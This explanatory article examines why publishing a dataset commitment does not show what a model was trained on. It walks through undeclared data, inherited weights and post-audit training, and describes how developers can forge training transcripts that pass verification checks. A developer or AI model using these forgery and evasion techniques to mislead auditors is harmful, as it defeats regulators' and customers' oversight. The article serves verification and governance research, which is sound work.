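# Why a committed dataset does not bind what a model was actually trained on

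## What does publishing a dataset commitment fix?

A dataset commitment is a short published value that fixes the contents of a dataset without revealing them. It is usually a cryptographic hash or, for a large dataset, a Merkle root, which is a single hash computed from the hashes of all the records. An AI developer can publish one to support a statement about training data, for instance that a model never saw a benchmark's test questions, or that its corpus held only licensed text. California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act already require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators have few ways to check whether those summaries are true.

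The developer (the "prover" in cryptography) trains the model and makes the statement about its training data. The verifier, perhaps a regulator or a customer, checks that statement. The commitment covers a set of files, but the statement is about a model, so a developer can commit to a clean dataset, train on other data as well, and never contradict the published value.

### Hashes and Merkle roots

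A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing one character produces an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A developer could hash a whole dataset as one file, but then nobody could check a single record without receiving all of them. A Merkle tree removes that problem. In the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates, it is a binary tree in which every node above the bottom row is a hash of its children. Take a dataset of four records, the numbers 4, 8, 3 and 7, and write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings:

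```
h1 = H(4)    h2 = H(8)    h3 = H(3)    h4 = H(7)
h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)          h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
```

Changing the third record from 3 to 5 changes h3, which changes h34, which changes the root. The tree can also cover labels. In the pipeline of *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a defence against tampering with training data, each bottom-row hash covers a sample's identifier, label and files, so flipping one label changes the root.

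Opening a commitment means revealing committed data so that others can check it against the published value. The developer can open the whole dataset, letting the verifier rebuild the tree, or open one record by revealing it with its Merkle path. For the third record, the path is h4 and h12. The verifier hashes the record, joins the result with h4 and hashes again, then joins that with h12, hashes once more, and compares the result with the root. The path grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so checking one record among a billion takes a path of only about thirty hashes.

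A path shows that a record is present, but a claim that a dataset is clean is usually a claim that certain records are absent. Proving absence requires more than a path. Either the verifier must see the whole bottom row of the tree, or the developer must build the tree in sorted order and prove that the order is right. In a sorted tree, two neighbouring records show that no record lies between them.

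### Binding and hiding

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a commitment scheme, an algorithm that takes a message m and a random value ρ and returns a commitment, com = Commit(m; ρ). The scheme is binding if nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages. It is hiding if com reveals nothing about m.

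The random value keeps the commitment from revealing the file. A plain hash conceals a file only from people who cannot guess its contents, since anyone who can guess them can hash the guess and compare. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for pricing training data, mixes a random value into its commitment to a model's parameters for this reason. However, the bottom row of its Merkle tree consists of plain hashes of the documents, so someone with a copy of a web page could test whether a hash revealed in another document's path belongs to that page.

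Binding also depends on how the hash tree is built. If a scheme hashes records and inner nodes in the same way, a dataset of two records, the strings h1 ‖ h2 and h3 ‖ h4, has the same root as the four numbers above. A draft of the IETF specification by Laurie prevents this by putting one byte in front of records and a different byte in front of inner nodes before hashing. Xu and colleagues' tree duplicates the last node in any row with an odd number of nodes, so the records 4, 8, 3 and the records 4, 8, 3, 3 give the same root unless the developer also publishes the number of records. This matters because repeated records affect training. Such faults are easy to repair, but a commitment with none of them still does not solve the verifier's main problem.

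### The parts of a training run

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its outputs. A run starts from initial weights, which are either random or inherited from an earlier model. The training program draws a batch of records, works out how to change the weights so that they fit the batch better, applies the change, and draws the next batch. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write one step as a function

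f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁),

where θ stands for the weights, d for the batch, and s for the optimizer state, the running quantities that the update rule carries from one step to the next. Along the way the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at one point in training. The weights after the last step are the finished model. The training transcript is the record of all this: the data in order, the code, the settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints.

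A model with a single weight is enough to show the gap. The weight starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway towards the average of a two-record batch. The batch (4, 8) has an average of 6, so the weight moves to 3, and the developer saves a checkpoint. The batch (3, 7) has an average of 5, so the weight ends at 4. If the same two batches came in the opposite order, the weight would end at 4.25. If they came in the original order but the weight started at 8, it would end at 6. If the developer added a third batch to the original run, containing the undeclared records 9 and 11, the weight would end at 7.

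The Merkle root of the dataset is identical in all four cases because the dataset contains the same four records, 4, 8, 3 and 7, each time. The root fixes the order of the records in the tree, but the training program can read them in a different order or read other files.

Real models have billions of weights, but the dependence is the same. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, describes a run as a chain of networks from f₀ to f_k and observes that the initial weights, the training function and the list of records used at each step together determine the result. His hash tree, designed at Germany's federal office for information security, accordingly contains all of these as well as hashes of the data. (Determinism is an idealisation. Small numerical differences in hardware mean that two runs of the same recipe rarely agree to the last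 digit.)

### The file claim and the training claim

A developer who publishes a dataset commitment beside a model invites the public to believe two things:

- **The file claim:** this value fixes dataset D.
- **The training claim:** weights W came from training on D and nothing else.

The definition of a commitment scheme involves a message and a random value but no model weights, so it covers only the file claim. In the one-weight example, the run that ended at 7 breaks no cryptography, and the commitment is still perfectly binding.

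Committing to the weights as well as the dataset still does not show that the model was trained on that dataset. In the certification schemes that Luck and colleagues analyse, the developer publishes one commitment to the model and another to the training data. These fix the model and the dataset, but any relation between the two needs a separate proof, which covers only the relation it was built for. For example, a proof that the model is accurate on a test set does not show where the weights came from.

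In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) treat verifying the training claim as a separate problem. In their scenario, a developer trains weights W* on data D* that breaks the verifier's rules, then reports a different dataset D to hide this. The verifier needs a set of tests that the developer will pass, with high probability, if and only if the reported dataset is the true one. Choi and colleagues call this a "Proof-of-Training-Data" and offer tools towards one, but warn that none of them is provably robust.

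Shen and colleagues divide the training claim into two parts, using terms from information retrieval. Precision means that the developer used the disclosed records, and recall means that it used no others. The words "and nothing else" require recall, which Shen and colleagues consider very difficult to verify unless the verifier already knows which missing records to test for. Data addition, meaning training on undeclared data as well as the declared dataset, violates only recall. The developer in the example did train on 4, 8, 3 and 7, and could honestly show that it did.

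Checking data against a commitment takes far less computation than checking that a model was trained on that data. Berghoff's verifier checks that the signature on the root is authentic, that the stated details of the run hash to the root, that the training data match their stored hashes, and that rerunning the training from the initial weights yields the delivered network. He treats the computation needed for the first three checks as negligible compared with the fourth. A commitment with no proof, attestation or audit linking it to a model supports only those first three checks. Xu and colleagues say that the cryptographic layer of their own system protects the integrity of records but does not prove that anyone carried out the training correctly.

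Once a dataset commitment is public, the developer cannot replace an embarrassing file with a harmless one before handing the dataset to a court or an auditor. The commitment also protects an honest trainer from outsiders who tamper with the files. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, the trainer recomputes the root before loading any data and aborts if the files have changed since the commitment. But that check runs on the trainer's own machine, so a dishonest trainer can skip it.

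### What a date adds

A hash carries no date, so to show when a commitment existed, the developer needs a timestamp from a source that the developer cannot rewrite, such as an append-only public log or a blockchain. A trusted timestamp shows that the committed files existed by that date, but not how much older they are or what other files the developer held. A developer can also timestamp several datasets and later open whichever one suits. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain methods in AI, lists confusing records with proofs as a common misconception in the field. According to the survey, a blockchain can guarantee that nobody has altered a record since its submission, but it cannot guarantee that the record was true when submitted.

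It matters a good deal whether the commitment is dated before or after training. After training, the developer knows how the model turned out and may know which documents people are likely to object to. The developer can then delete those documents from a copy of the corpus, hash the rest, and get a genuine timestamp for a dataset that no model was trained on.

Luck and colleagues studied a related setting, audits of a model's accuracy, and measured what a developer can gain by seeing the audit data before committing to a model. The developer could forge training data so that a model honestly trained on it scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The commitments and proofs in such an audit can all be valid and still not prevent this, because they cover choices the developer made after seeing the audit data.

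Committing to a dataset before training removes this freedom to fit the dataset to the outcome, and it gives later checks a fixed dataset to test against. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for cases where one party owns the model and another runs the training, the owner publishes Merkle roots of the dataset and the initial model before the run begins. The owner also publishes the number of steps and the training rule, including the optimizer, loss function, batch size and preprocessing. Everyone can then work out in advance which batch belongs to which step. Choi and colleagues similarly have the developer commit beforehand to the random seed used in training, to limit how many different training histories could honestly lead to the same final weights.

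Even so, an early date does not prove that the model was trained on the committed files. The developer can commit to the clean files on Monday and start training on other files on Tuesday. Often the verifier cannot even tell whether the commitment came before training, since the timestamp shows when the files were committed and only the developer knows when training began. A commitment published three months before a model's release may still have been made after the model was trained.

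### Four ways to support the training claim

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes provenance records, which can show which datasets were eligible for a run, from proofs, which show which batches and updates the run actually used. Evidence of actual use can come from four sources.

- **Retraining:** the developer gives the verifier the training transcript, and the verifier re-runs some of the segments between checkpoints to see whether the declared data lead from one checkpoint to the next.
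- **Zero-knowledge proof of training:** the developer proves mathematically that the committed weights result from a stated training procedure on the committed data while revealing neither, and under the definition in *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to decision-tree models, only someone who knows such a dataset and model can produce a valid proof.
- **Trusted hardware:** the run takes place inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and a key held in the hardware signs an attestation of what code ran and, if the code records it, on what inputs.
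- **Custody:** an independent party holds the data, the training transcript or the computing cluster, and can therefore testify to what went into the run.

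## How can a model be trained on data outside the commitment?

Evidence for the training claim has to rule out every route by which undeclared data could reach the model. A model with one parameter is enough to show the routes. It learns the mean of the numbers it reads, one record at a time. After reading its nth record, x, it changes its weight from w to

w + (x − w)/n.

Suppose the developer commits to the dataset {1, 2, 3}. Training on those three numbers brings the weight to 2. If the developer also trains on an undeclared 10, the weight ends at 4. The commitment opens correctly in both cases, because the relation that an opening proves, com = Commit(D; ρ), contains no weights. The training claim needs a relation that does contain the weights W:

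com_D = Commit(D; ρ), com_W = Commit(W; σ), and W = Train(W₀, D, M)

Here σ is a second random value, W₀ is the initial weights, and M is the rest of the recipe, including the code, settings and seeds. ZkAudit, a system covered in the survey by Allen and colleagues, uses a relation of this kind. The developer commits to the dataset and the weights, and proves that the committed weights resulted from training on the committed dataset. Auditors can later ask for any function of the two, with a proof that the developer computed it correctly.

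Even the longer relation leaves room for undeclared data. W₀ may already depend on other records, and W may not be the model that people end up using. In the running example, the 10 can enter at three different points:

| Where the 10 enters | The weight, step by step |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| Between the committed records | 1, 5.5, 4.33, 4 |
| Before the declared run | 10, then 5.5, 4.33, 4 |
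| After the declared run | 1, 1.5, 2, then 4 |

All three runs that include the 10 end with a weight of exactly 4, so the verifier can't tell from the final weight which run produced it. The verifier needs a separate check for each.

### Extra records in or between batches

A developer can add undeclared records to the declared batches, or put them in new batches and interleave those with the declared ones. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer could also prepare two datasets, each with its own properly derived seed, alternate between them during training, and report only one.

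A commitment alone does not link each training batch to the Merkle root. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a seed and the step number determine which records belong in a batch, and the developer reveals their Merkle paths. If the choice of records must stay secret, the developer instead proves in zero knowledge that it knows a set of records whose paths lead to the root. But valid paths for ten records do not rule out an eleventh record from outside the commitment in the same batch, so the verifier also needs evidence that the update came from exactly those ten.

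The verifier must also know that no update happened between the declared steps. Liu and Sharma have the training software log a fingerprint of the weights and the optimizer state before and after every step, and their verifier rejects the log if the end of one step does not match the start of the next. In the second row of the table, the step on record 1 ends at a weight of 1, but the step on record 2 starts at 5.5. If the developer hides the 10 inside the first step, the fingerprints match. Someone must then repeat that step to show the verifier that record 1 alone gives a weight of 1, not 5.5. Repeating every step would mean training the model again, so practical schemes repeat only a sample of steps. Choi and colleagues concede that their own tests would miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few places.

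Data can also enter through the program. A training script could contain a thousand documents as constants and mix them into each update, and every batch would still open correctly. Repeating the steps would not reveal the documents, because the repeated steps would run the same script. Liu and Sharma therefore require the update function f to be short, with K(f) ≤ B, where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate K in general, so they suggest measuring the length of the code after it is compiled to an intermediate form. A short program can still hold a few sentences, so the bound limits hidden data but does not exclude it.

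### Initial weights that already depend on other data

Choi and colleagues briefly mention the crudest version of this trick, in which the developer declares the finished model as the starting point (W₀ = W*). The developer then has very little training to account for.

Commercial developers often start from another model's weights, and they do not always disclose it. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released the coding model Composer 2 without disclosing that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this came out after Kimi employees examined the model. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* (2026) says instead that an outside developer noticed a Kimi identifier in a response from Cursor's interface. Cursor then confirmed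 it, and one of its vice presidents said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model, as The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports.

Cursor had a licence to use Kimi, and the reports mention no dataset commitment. If Cursor had committed to every file it trained on, the commitment would have been an accurate and complete account of its own training, but it would have covered none of the data behind the quarter inherited from Kimi.

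Adding the initial weights to the commitment does not settle where they came from. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), propose that the developer publish one hash over the procedure, the dataset and the initial weights before training:

h = H( H(procedure) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(W₀) )

Committing to the initial weights, W₀, stops the developer from swapping them later, but the developer can still commit to any starting value, such as 10 instead of 0. The origin of W₀ still needs to be checked. It should be either a random draw or an earlier training run with evidence of its own.

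For a random draw, the verifier could test whether the initial weights look random. But Choi and colleagues cite attacks showing that such tests are loose enough for a developer to choose a convenient starting point and still pass. Their alternative takes the choice away. The developer computes a seed from the dataset itself,

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ r ),

where d₁ to d_a are the records and r is a 32-bit number that the developer may pick in order to run several experiments. One public generator turns s into the initial weights and another turns it into the order of the data. A verifier who has only the hashes of the records can recompute both and reject a run that starts anywhere else. Changing a single bit of one record gives a new seed, and with it new initial weights and a new order.

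If the starting weights come from an earlier run, the evidence has to cover that run too, all the way back to a random initialization. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give this as a reason to work on pre-training first, since nothing built on an unverifiable base model can be verified either. In Cursor's case, the evidence would have had to come partly from Moonshot. The same is true of Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026 and built from the same Kimi checkpoint.

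The initial optimizer state needs to be checked too. In the third row of the table, the inherited weight of 10 comes with a count of one record already read. If the developer had to reset the count to zero, the first committed record would completely overwrite the 10, and the run would end at 2. Liu and Sharma's verifier therefore starts with a copy of both the initial weights and the initial optimizer state.

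A verifier who suspects that a model was built from a particular ancestor can check statistically. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents tests of whether two models started from independent random weights, whatever data each was trained on. Across all 210 pairs of 21 openly available models, the tests correctly identified every pair that was not independent, and they remained effective when one model had been trained much further. A test like this could confirm a suspicion about Kimi. But it requires the weights of both models, so it can't catch a developer who starts from a model that nobody else has seen.

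### After the declared run

A developer can train a model on only the committed data, prove it, and then train the model further on other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to control access to training data, divides compliance into three claims: that the developer used the trust's data, that it used no other data, and that the model it deploys is the one the trust verified. The third claim covers further training after verification. Without it, the developer could pass the audit with one model and serve customers another.

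In this case, nothing links the last proved checkpoint to the released weights. Liu and Sharma bound the chance that a verifier accepts a flawless record alongside a model that is not in it, separately from the chance that it accepts a record containing invalid steps. Their verifier recomputes the fingerprint from the weights it has received and searches the record for it. It then checks a full hash of the checkpoint and a sample of individual weight values. Harmless changes to the weights also break the match. For example, compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run changes the hash, so the developer has to declare the compression as a step that the verifier can repeat.

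If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can compare them with the verified hash. If the developer offers access only through an interface, users can't see the weights to check them. For that case, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests enlisting the company that rents computers to the developer. The trust sends the company the hash of the verified weights, and the company refuses to run any model that does not match. This depends on the company being honest and on the developer not owning the hardware.

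A developer with its own hardware is harder to check. If the trust holds a copy of the verified weights, it can send secret, unusual inputs to the deployed model and compare the probabilities in the answers with those from its copy. Developers sometimes add noise or watermarks to outputs to prevent copying, so they would have to disclose these methods. If only the developer has the final weights, the trust can do little, according to the proposal.

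Deployed models also change. A chatbot's users rate its answers, and the developer may train on those ratings and replace the model with the updated version. Evidence about the previous version does not cover this additional training.

### Data that does not exist when the commitment is made

In the cases so far, the committed dataset was complete before training started. In reinforcement learning, however, the model generates much of the training data during training. *ReSyn* (2026), which builds practice problems for reasoning models, describes the usual loop. The training program draws a question, the current model writes several candidate answers, and a checking program scores each one 1 or 0. An update then makes the high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model writes the next set of answers.

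Even small experiments generate large amounts of data during training. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports training on about 12,000 mathematics questions, with eight answers per question and up to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer. One pass over the questions therefore produces about 96,000 answers and up to about 1.5 billion tokens. A developer could commit to the questions in advance but not to the answers, because the answers depend on weights that do not exist yet. Even the choice of questions is not fully settled beforehand, since the training program drops questions that turn out to be uninformative.

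The developer has to commit to each batch of generated answers after the model writes it and before using it for an update. If the developer waited until the end of the run, it could substitute a cleaner set of answers, just as it could with a corpus committed after training. Each commitment has to include the hash of the previous one, so that nobody can later replace one in the middle.

The verifier's timing matters too. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step, and the auditor reveals which steps it will inspect only after signing the end of the chain. If the developer knew the selection earlier, it could prepare honest records for those steps alone.

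That design covers ordinary pre-training, and its designers estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away. They list reinforcement learning among thirteen open problems and say it would require the developer to commit to the random seeds used in generating text. The committed weights and seed would then determine each answer, and a verifier could have a sample of answers regenerated. Many methods also penalise the trained model for drifting away from a frozen reference model, so the commitments must identify the reference model. They must also fix the reward. A rule such as "the code passes these tests" can go into the stated procedure, but a reward model is itself a trained network and needs its own commitment and evidence. If a reward model was trained on undeclared ratings, those ratings would influence the new model through the scores, even though no undeclared record appeared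 in a batch.

Regenerating an answer also requires knowing which version or versions of the model generated it. In *RollVerify* (2026), a method for speeding up reinforcement learning, the training program stops generating once enough answers are complete, stores the unfinished ones, updates the model, and resumes them later. One answer can then contain segments from several versions, so the record has to match each segment to the weights that generated it. Seeds also do not determine outside data, such as a human rating or a web page that the model looked up, so the developer has to record those as they arrive.

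Choi and colleagues can handle a milder case, in which datasets arrive in sequence and the developer trains on each before seeing the next. The developer derives a new seed from each dataset, which works if each is large enough that nobody can search through the possible orders. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning because their defence needs the data in advance, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as a limit of their protocol.

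Committed data may itself derive from other sources, a problem that none of these checks address. *Composition-RL* filtered a set of physics questions by removing every question for which all eight answers from an existing model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, were judged wrong, which left about 8,200. The remaining questions need not contain any of Qwen's text, but its answers determined which ones were kept. A developer could commit to this dataset truthfully, train on nothing else, and satisfy every check described above. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes each record's source, licence and preprocessing in the hash, but hashing a record does not verify that its stated source is true. Establishing where the records came from requires a separate inquiry from checking which records the model was trained on.

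### The formal requirement

Choi and colleagues turn the verifier's task into a definition. An honest developer trains on the true dataset D* with recipe M* and obtains final weights W*, along with supporting evidence J*, such as the checkpoints. The verifier runs a test V that outputs 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The test is a valid proof of training data if it meets two conditions:

```
True dataset:    Pr[ V(D*, M*, J*, W*) = 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ₁
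False dataset:   Pr[ V(D, M, J, W*) = 0 ]    ≥ 1 − δ₂
                 for every feasible adversary that presents D ≠ D*
```

Both error rates, δ₁ and δ₂, must be far below one half. In the second condition, the adversary knows everything about the true run and invents a false dataset D, a recipe M and evidence J to go with the real weights. "Feasible" excludes only impossible amounts of computation, so the adversary may use more than the original run did. Proof of learning, an older problem, is only about whether someone did the work of training a model, so a solution only has to stop forgers who want to use less computation than the training took.

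The false-dataset condition can fail in two ways. The developer may present forged checkpoints that didn't come from training on D, and the verifier must detect them. Or training on D may actually produce W*. In the mean model, for example, a developer who trained on {1, 2, 3, 10} and got 4 could commit to {3, 4, 5}, whose mean is also 4. The verifier could repeat the entire run on the committed data and find nothing wrong.

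Choi and colleagues accept that no defence is possible for some simple models, which end up near the same weights whatever their initial weights. For large neural networks, they argue informally that a second dataset is very hard to find if the initial weights and the order of the training data both come from the dataset's hash. They leave a full proof to future work.

The definition also counts a dataset that differs from D* in just one record as false, so the verifier should reject it. But Choi and colleagues say that a test using much less compute than the original training run will almost certainly miss differences of a few records, so they concentrate on catching larger ones. That may be enough to check a claim that a model was not trained on a large body of text about some forbidden subject, but it is not enough for a copyright dispute over one book.

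The definition stops at W*, so it has to be combined with a check on the model that people actually use. For a deployed model, a verifier needs all of the following tied together:

1. Data: every record in every batch opens to a commitment that the developer published before the step that used it, and this includes records generated during the run.
2. Order: a seed fixed in advance determines which records belong to which step, and each step starts from the weights and optimizer state that the previous step produced.
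3. Initial weights: the starting weights and optimizer state come from a public seed, or from an earlier run that passes this same list.
4. Procedure: the developer has committed to the code, the settings and any reward or reference model, and the code is too short to hold a dataset.
5. Final weights: the weights after the last declared step have the same hash as the weights that the developer presents as the finished model.
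6. Deployed model: someone other than the developer confirms that the model serving users has that hash, and does so again after every update.

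## Can the finished model show which data produced it?

A verifier cannot work backwards from the finished weight to the data in the one-weight model that learns an average, because {1, 2, 3, 10} and {3, 4, 5} both give a weight of 4.

Saved checkpoints don't show which data produced the model either. In the other one-weight model, which moves halfway towards each batch's average, the batches (4, 8) and (3, 7) took the weight from 0 to 3 and then to 4. The batches (2, 10) and (1, 9) have the same averages, 6 and 5, so they produce the same weight at every step. The two datasets share no records, but a verifier who repeats every step of either transcript will find nothing wrong.

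### Nearly the same weights from separate datasets

Neural networks learn from averages too. For each record in a batch, the training program calculates a gradient, which determines how the weights should change to fit that record better. It then changes the weights according to the batch's average gradient, so different batches can change the weights in nearly the same way. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses this to show that a developer can reach near-identical weights from two datasets that don't overlap.

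Their subject was machine unlearning, which means removing someone's data from a trained model. A person may request this under the EU's data protection law. Retraining is expensive, so a developer might keep the old model and submit a forged transcript. The forgery keeps the real checkpoints but replaces each batch that contained the person's data. It passes if repeating each training step gives weights within a small distance ε of the next checkpoint, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between the weights.

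The proof relies on large batches. Suppose that all records come independently from one distribution. Write g(w, B) for the weights after one step from w on a batch B of b records, μ for the average outcome, and σ² for the variance of the outcome when the batch is a single record. Averaging over b records divides the variance by b, which gives

Pr[ ‖g(w, B) − μ‖ ≥ ε ] ≤ σ² / (bε²)

As the batch size b grows, nearly every batch leads to nearly the same weights. If two batches each produce weights within ε of μ, those weights are within 2ε of each other, so the developer can claim to have used one batch when it used the other. Thudi and colleagues extend this from one step to whole transcripts. They prove that, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of some larger dataset whose every training step can be reproduced within that tolerance from a dataset that shares no examples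 with it.

The theorem assumes that the developer can choose the batch size freely and draw unlimited new records from the distribution. These assumptions are generous, since if σ² is 1 and ε is 0.001, the bound is vacuous until a batch holds more than a million records. The theorem also shows only that a substitute dataset exists and gives no method for finding it.

However, smaller batches did fairly well in an experiment by Thudi and colleagues, who trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. They picked training steps that had used a particular image and searched the other images for substitute batches. With batches of 1,000, training on the substitutes produced a checkpoint about 10⁻⁶ from the true one. When the search could draw on only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance was still below 10⁻⁴.

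Thudi and colleagues conclude that the weights, or even the whole sequence of checkpoints, can't prove that a developer didn't train on a record. The claim has to be about the procedure the developer ran, which outsiders must be able to audit. Even proof that every computation was correct wouldn't be enough, because the developer could have run the computations correctly on the substitute records. Thudi and colleagues therefore also suggest restricting where the data may come from. A commitment published before training partly does this, since the developer must then find its substitutes among records it had already chosen.

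### Can a verifier detect a forged transcript?

Forged transcripts could also help a developer in court. Suppose someone accuses the developer of training on a particular record, using membership inference, which tests whether a record was in a model's training data by examining the model's behaviour. The developer answers with a transcript in which the record never appears. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, call this a "proof of repudiation". It shows that the developer could have arrived at almost the same model without the record, but not that the developer actually did.

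They produced such transcripts for image classifiers with up to 5.75 million weights. The transcripts were valid for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A transcript counted as valid if the forged model was close to the original and membership tests gave the same result on both. This standard is lenient, because a forged step can meet it and still be further from the true checkpoint than ordinary numerical noise would explain.

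The method also failed on outliers, since no batch of ordinary records has the same effect as one containing a very unusual record. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with one record per batch. If all the other records lie in a subspace and the disputed record lies outside it, their algorithm can't produce a valid transcript.

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reached the opposite conclusion by requiring the weights to match exactly. They give conditions under which a different batch provably can't produce the same weights, and a verifier can check these conditions efficiently on an actual checkpoint. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including those that the earlier methods had classed as forgeable. They also found that small errors grow during training until the final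 models clearly differ. A forged transcript may therefore pass if the verifier checks each step separately from its saved checkpoint, but if the verifier reruns training from the start, the results should diverge from the transcript.

Requiring an exact match is reasonable only if an honest rerun gives exactly the same numbers, and usually it doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Graphics processor (GPU) software tries several ways of doing a calculation and picks the fastest at that moment, so the order of the additions can change between runs.

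Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this harmless error and compared it with the error of forged batches. They trained four models, repeated each step ten times from the saved checkpoint, and recorded the largest distance. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, no model's error exceeded about 10⁻⁶. Errors were larger in the two 16-bit formats that developers use to speed up training:

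| Model and data | Weights | Largest error, float16 | Largest error, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, census records | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | not reported |
| VGGmini, small photographs | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Forged batches usually produced much larger errors. When the forger had to replace every record in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest harmless error in 32-bit and float16 arithmetic, and about 100 times in bfloat16. Even the 10⁻⁶ error that Thudi and colleagues achieved looks large beside the harmless error that Suliman and colleagues found for LeNet with batches of 1,000, which was about 10⁻⁸ when they repeated the steps on the same GPU.

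Some forgeries that replaced a single record in a batch were about as accurate as an honest rerun, while others were nearly 100,000 times worse. A record that the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so replacing it changes little. Early in training, when gradients are large, the forger often can't find a good substitute. The forger also has to replace the record every time it appears, usually once in each pass over the data. A large undeclared corpus that would fill whole batches is therefore much harder to disguise than one extra document.

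All this assumes that the verifier knows how much error to allow. A verifier who sets the tolerance at 10⁻⁸, the error on their own GPU, would fail an honest developer who trained on a different type of GPU, since errors between types can be larger. Suliman and colleagues measured errors of about 10⁻⁷ between two types. Turning off the automatic choice of calculation method eliminated the error on identical hardware but left an error of about 10⁻⁶ between the two types. A verifier who allows that much error could also accept a forgery as accurate as the one Thudi and colleagues made. The verifier therefore needs the original type of hardware, or careful measurements on several types.

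Someone might also find a better forging method. The earlier methods looked for substitutes within the training data, and, according to Suliman and colleagues, the proof by Baluta and colleagues applies only to those methods. Suliman and colleagues therefore ask whether any substitute at all could give exactly the same gradient. For fully connected classifiers with one record per batch, they prove that none can. For larger batches, they prove that infinitely many substitutes exist whenever

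d·b > d₁(d + b),

where d is the number of input values in a record, b is the batch size, and d₁ is the size of the network's first hidden layer. With 32 images of 784 pixels each and a hidden layer of 8 units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528. They constructed a substitute batch for this case and matched the gradient to about 10⁻⁷.

But a substitute like this may need pixel values that no real image file can hold, in which case the verifier can reject it. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid substitute is computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it. Their theory covers only fully connected classifiers, and their largest experiment used a network thousands of times smaller than today's leading language models.

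Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, extend the theory to a wider class of models. They show that the volume of the set of records whose gradients come within a tolerance ε of a target gradient is at most proportional to ε^((d−r)/2), where d is again the number of input values and r is a smaller number that depends on the model's gradients. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter makes this bound ten billion times smaller. The result is compatible with the theorem of Thudi and colleagues, because they fix the tolerance and let the batches grow, while this bound describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks.

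A forger doesn't pick records at random, though, so rarity alone doesn't prevent forgery. Dixit and colleagues expect engineered records to differ enough from natural data for a statistical test to detect them. That is plausible for photographs, but nobody has shown it for a web corpus that already contains spam, code and machine-generated text.

The verifier can also make forging harder by not letting the developer choose the batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a developer has removed records, selects batches with a random function whose output others can check. Deriving the order of the data from the dataset's hash has a similar effect. Neither method helps if the dataset contains another record with the same gradient as the removed one, so *zkUnlearner* also compares records and flags suspicious pairs.

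### Membership inference

All these checks require the training transcript. A verifier who has only the finished model, or only access to its answers, has to rely on statistics. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, defined the basic task as deciding, by querying a model, whether a given record was in its training data. They trained a second model to recognise how the first one's predictions differ between records it was trained on and records it wasn't. They found that classifiers they had trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon could be vulnerable to this attack.

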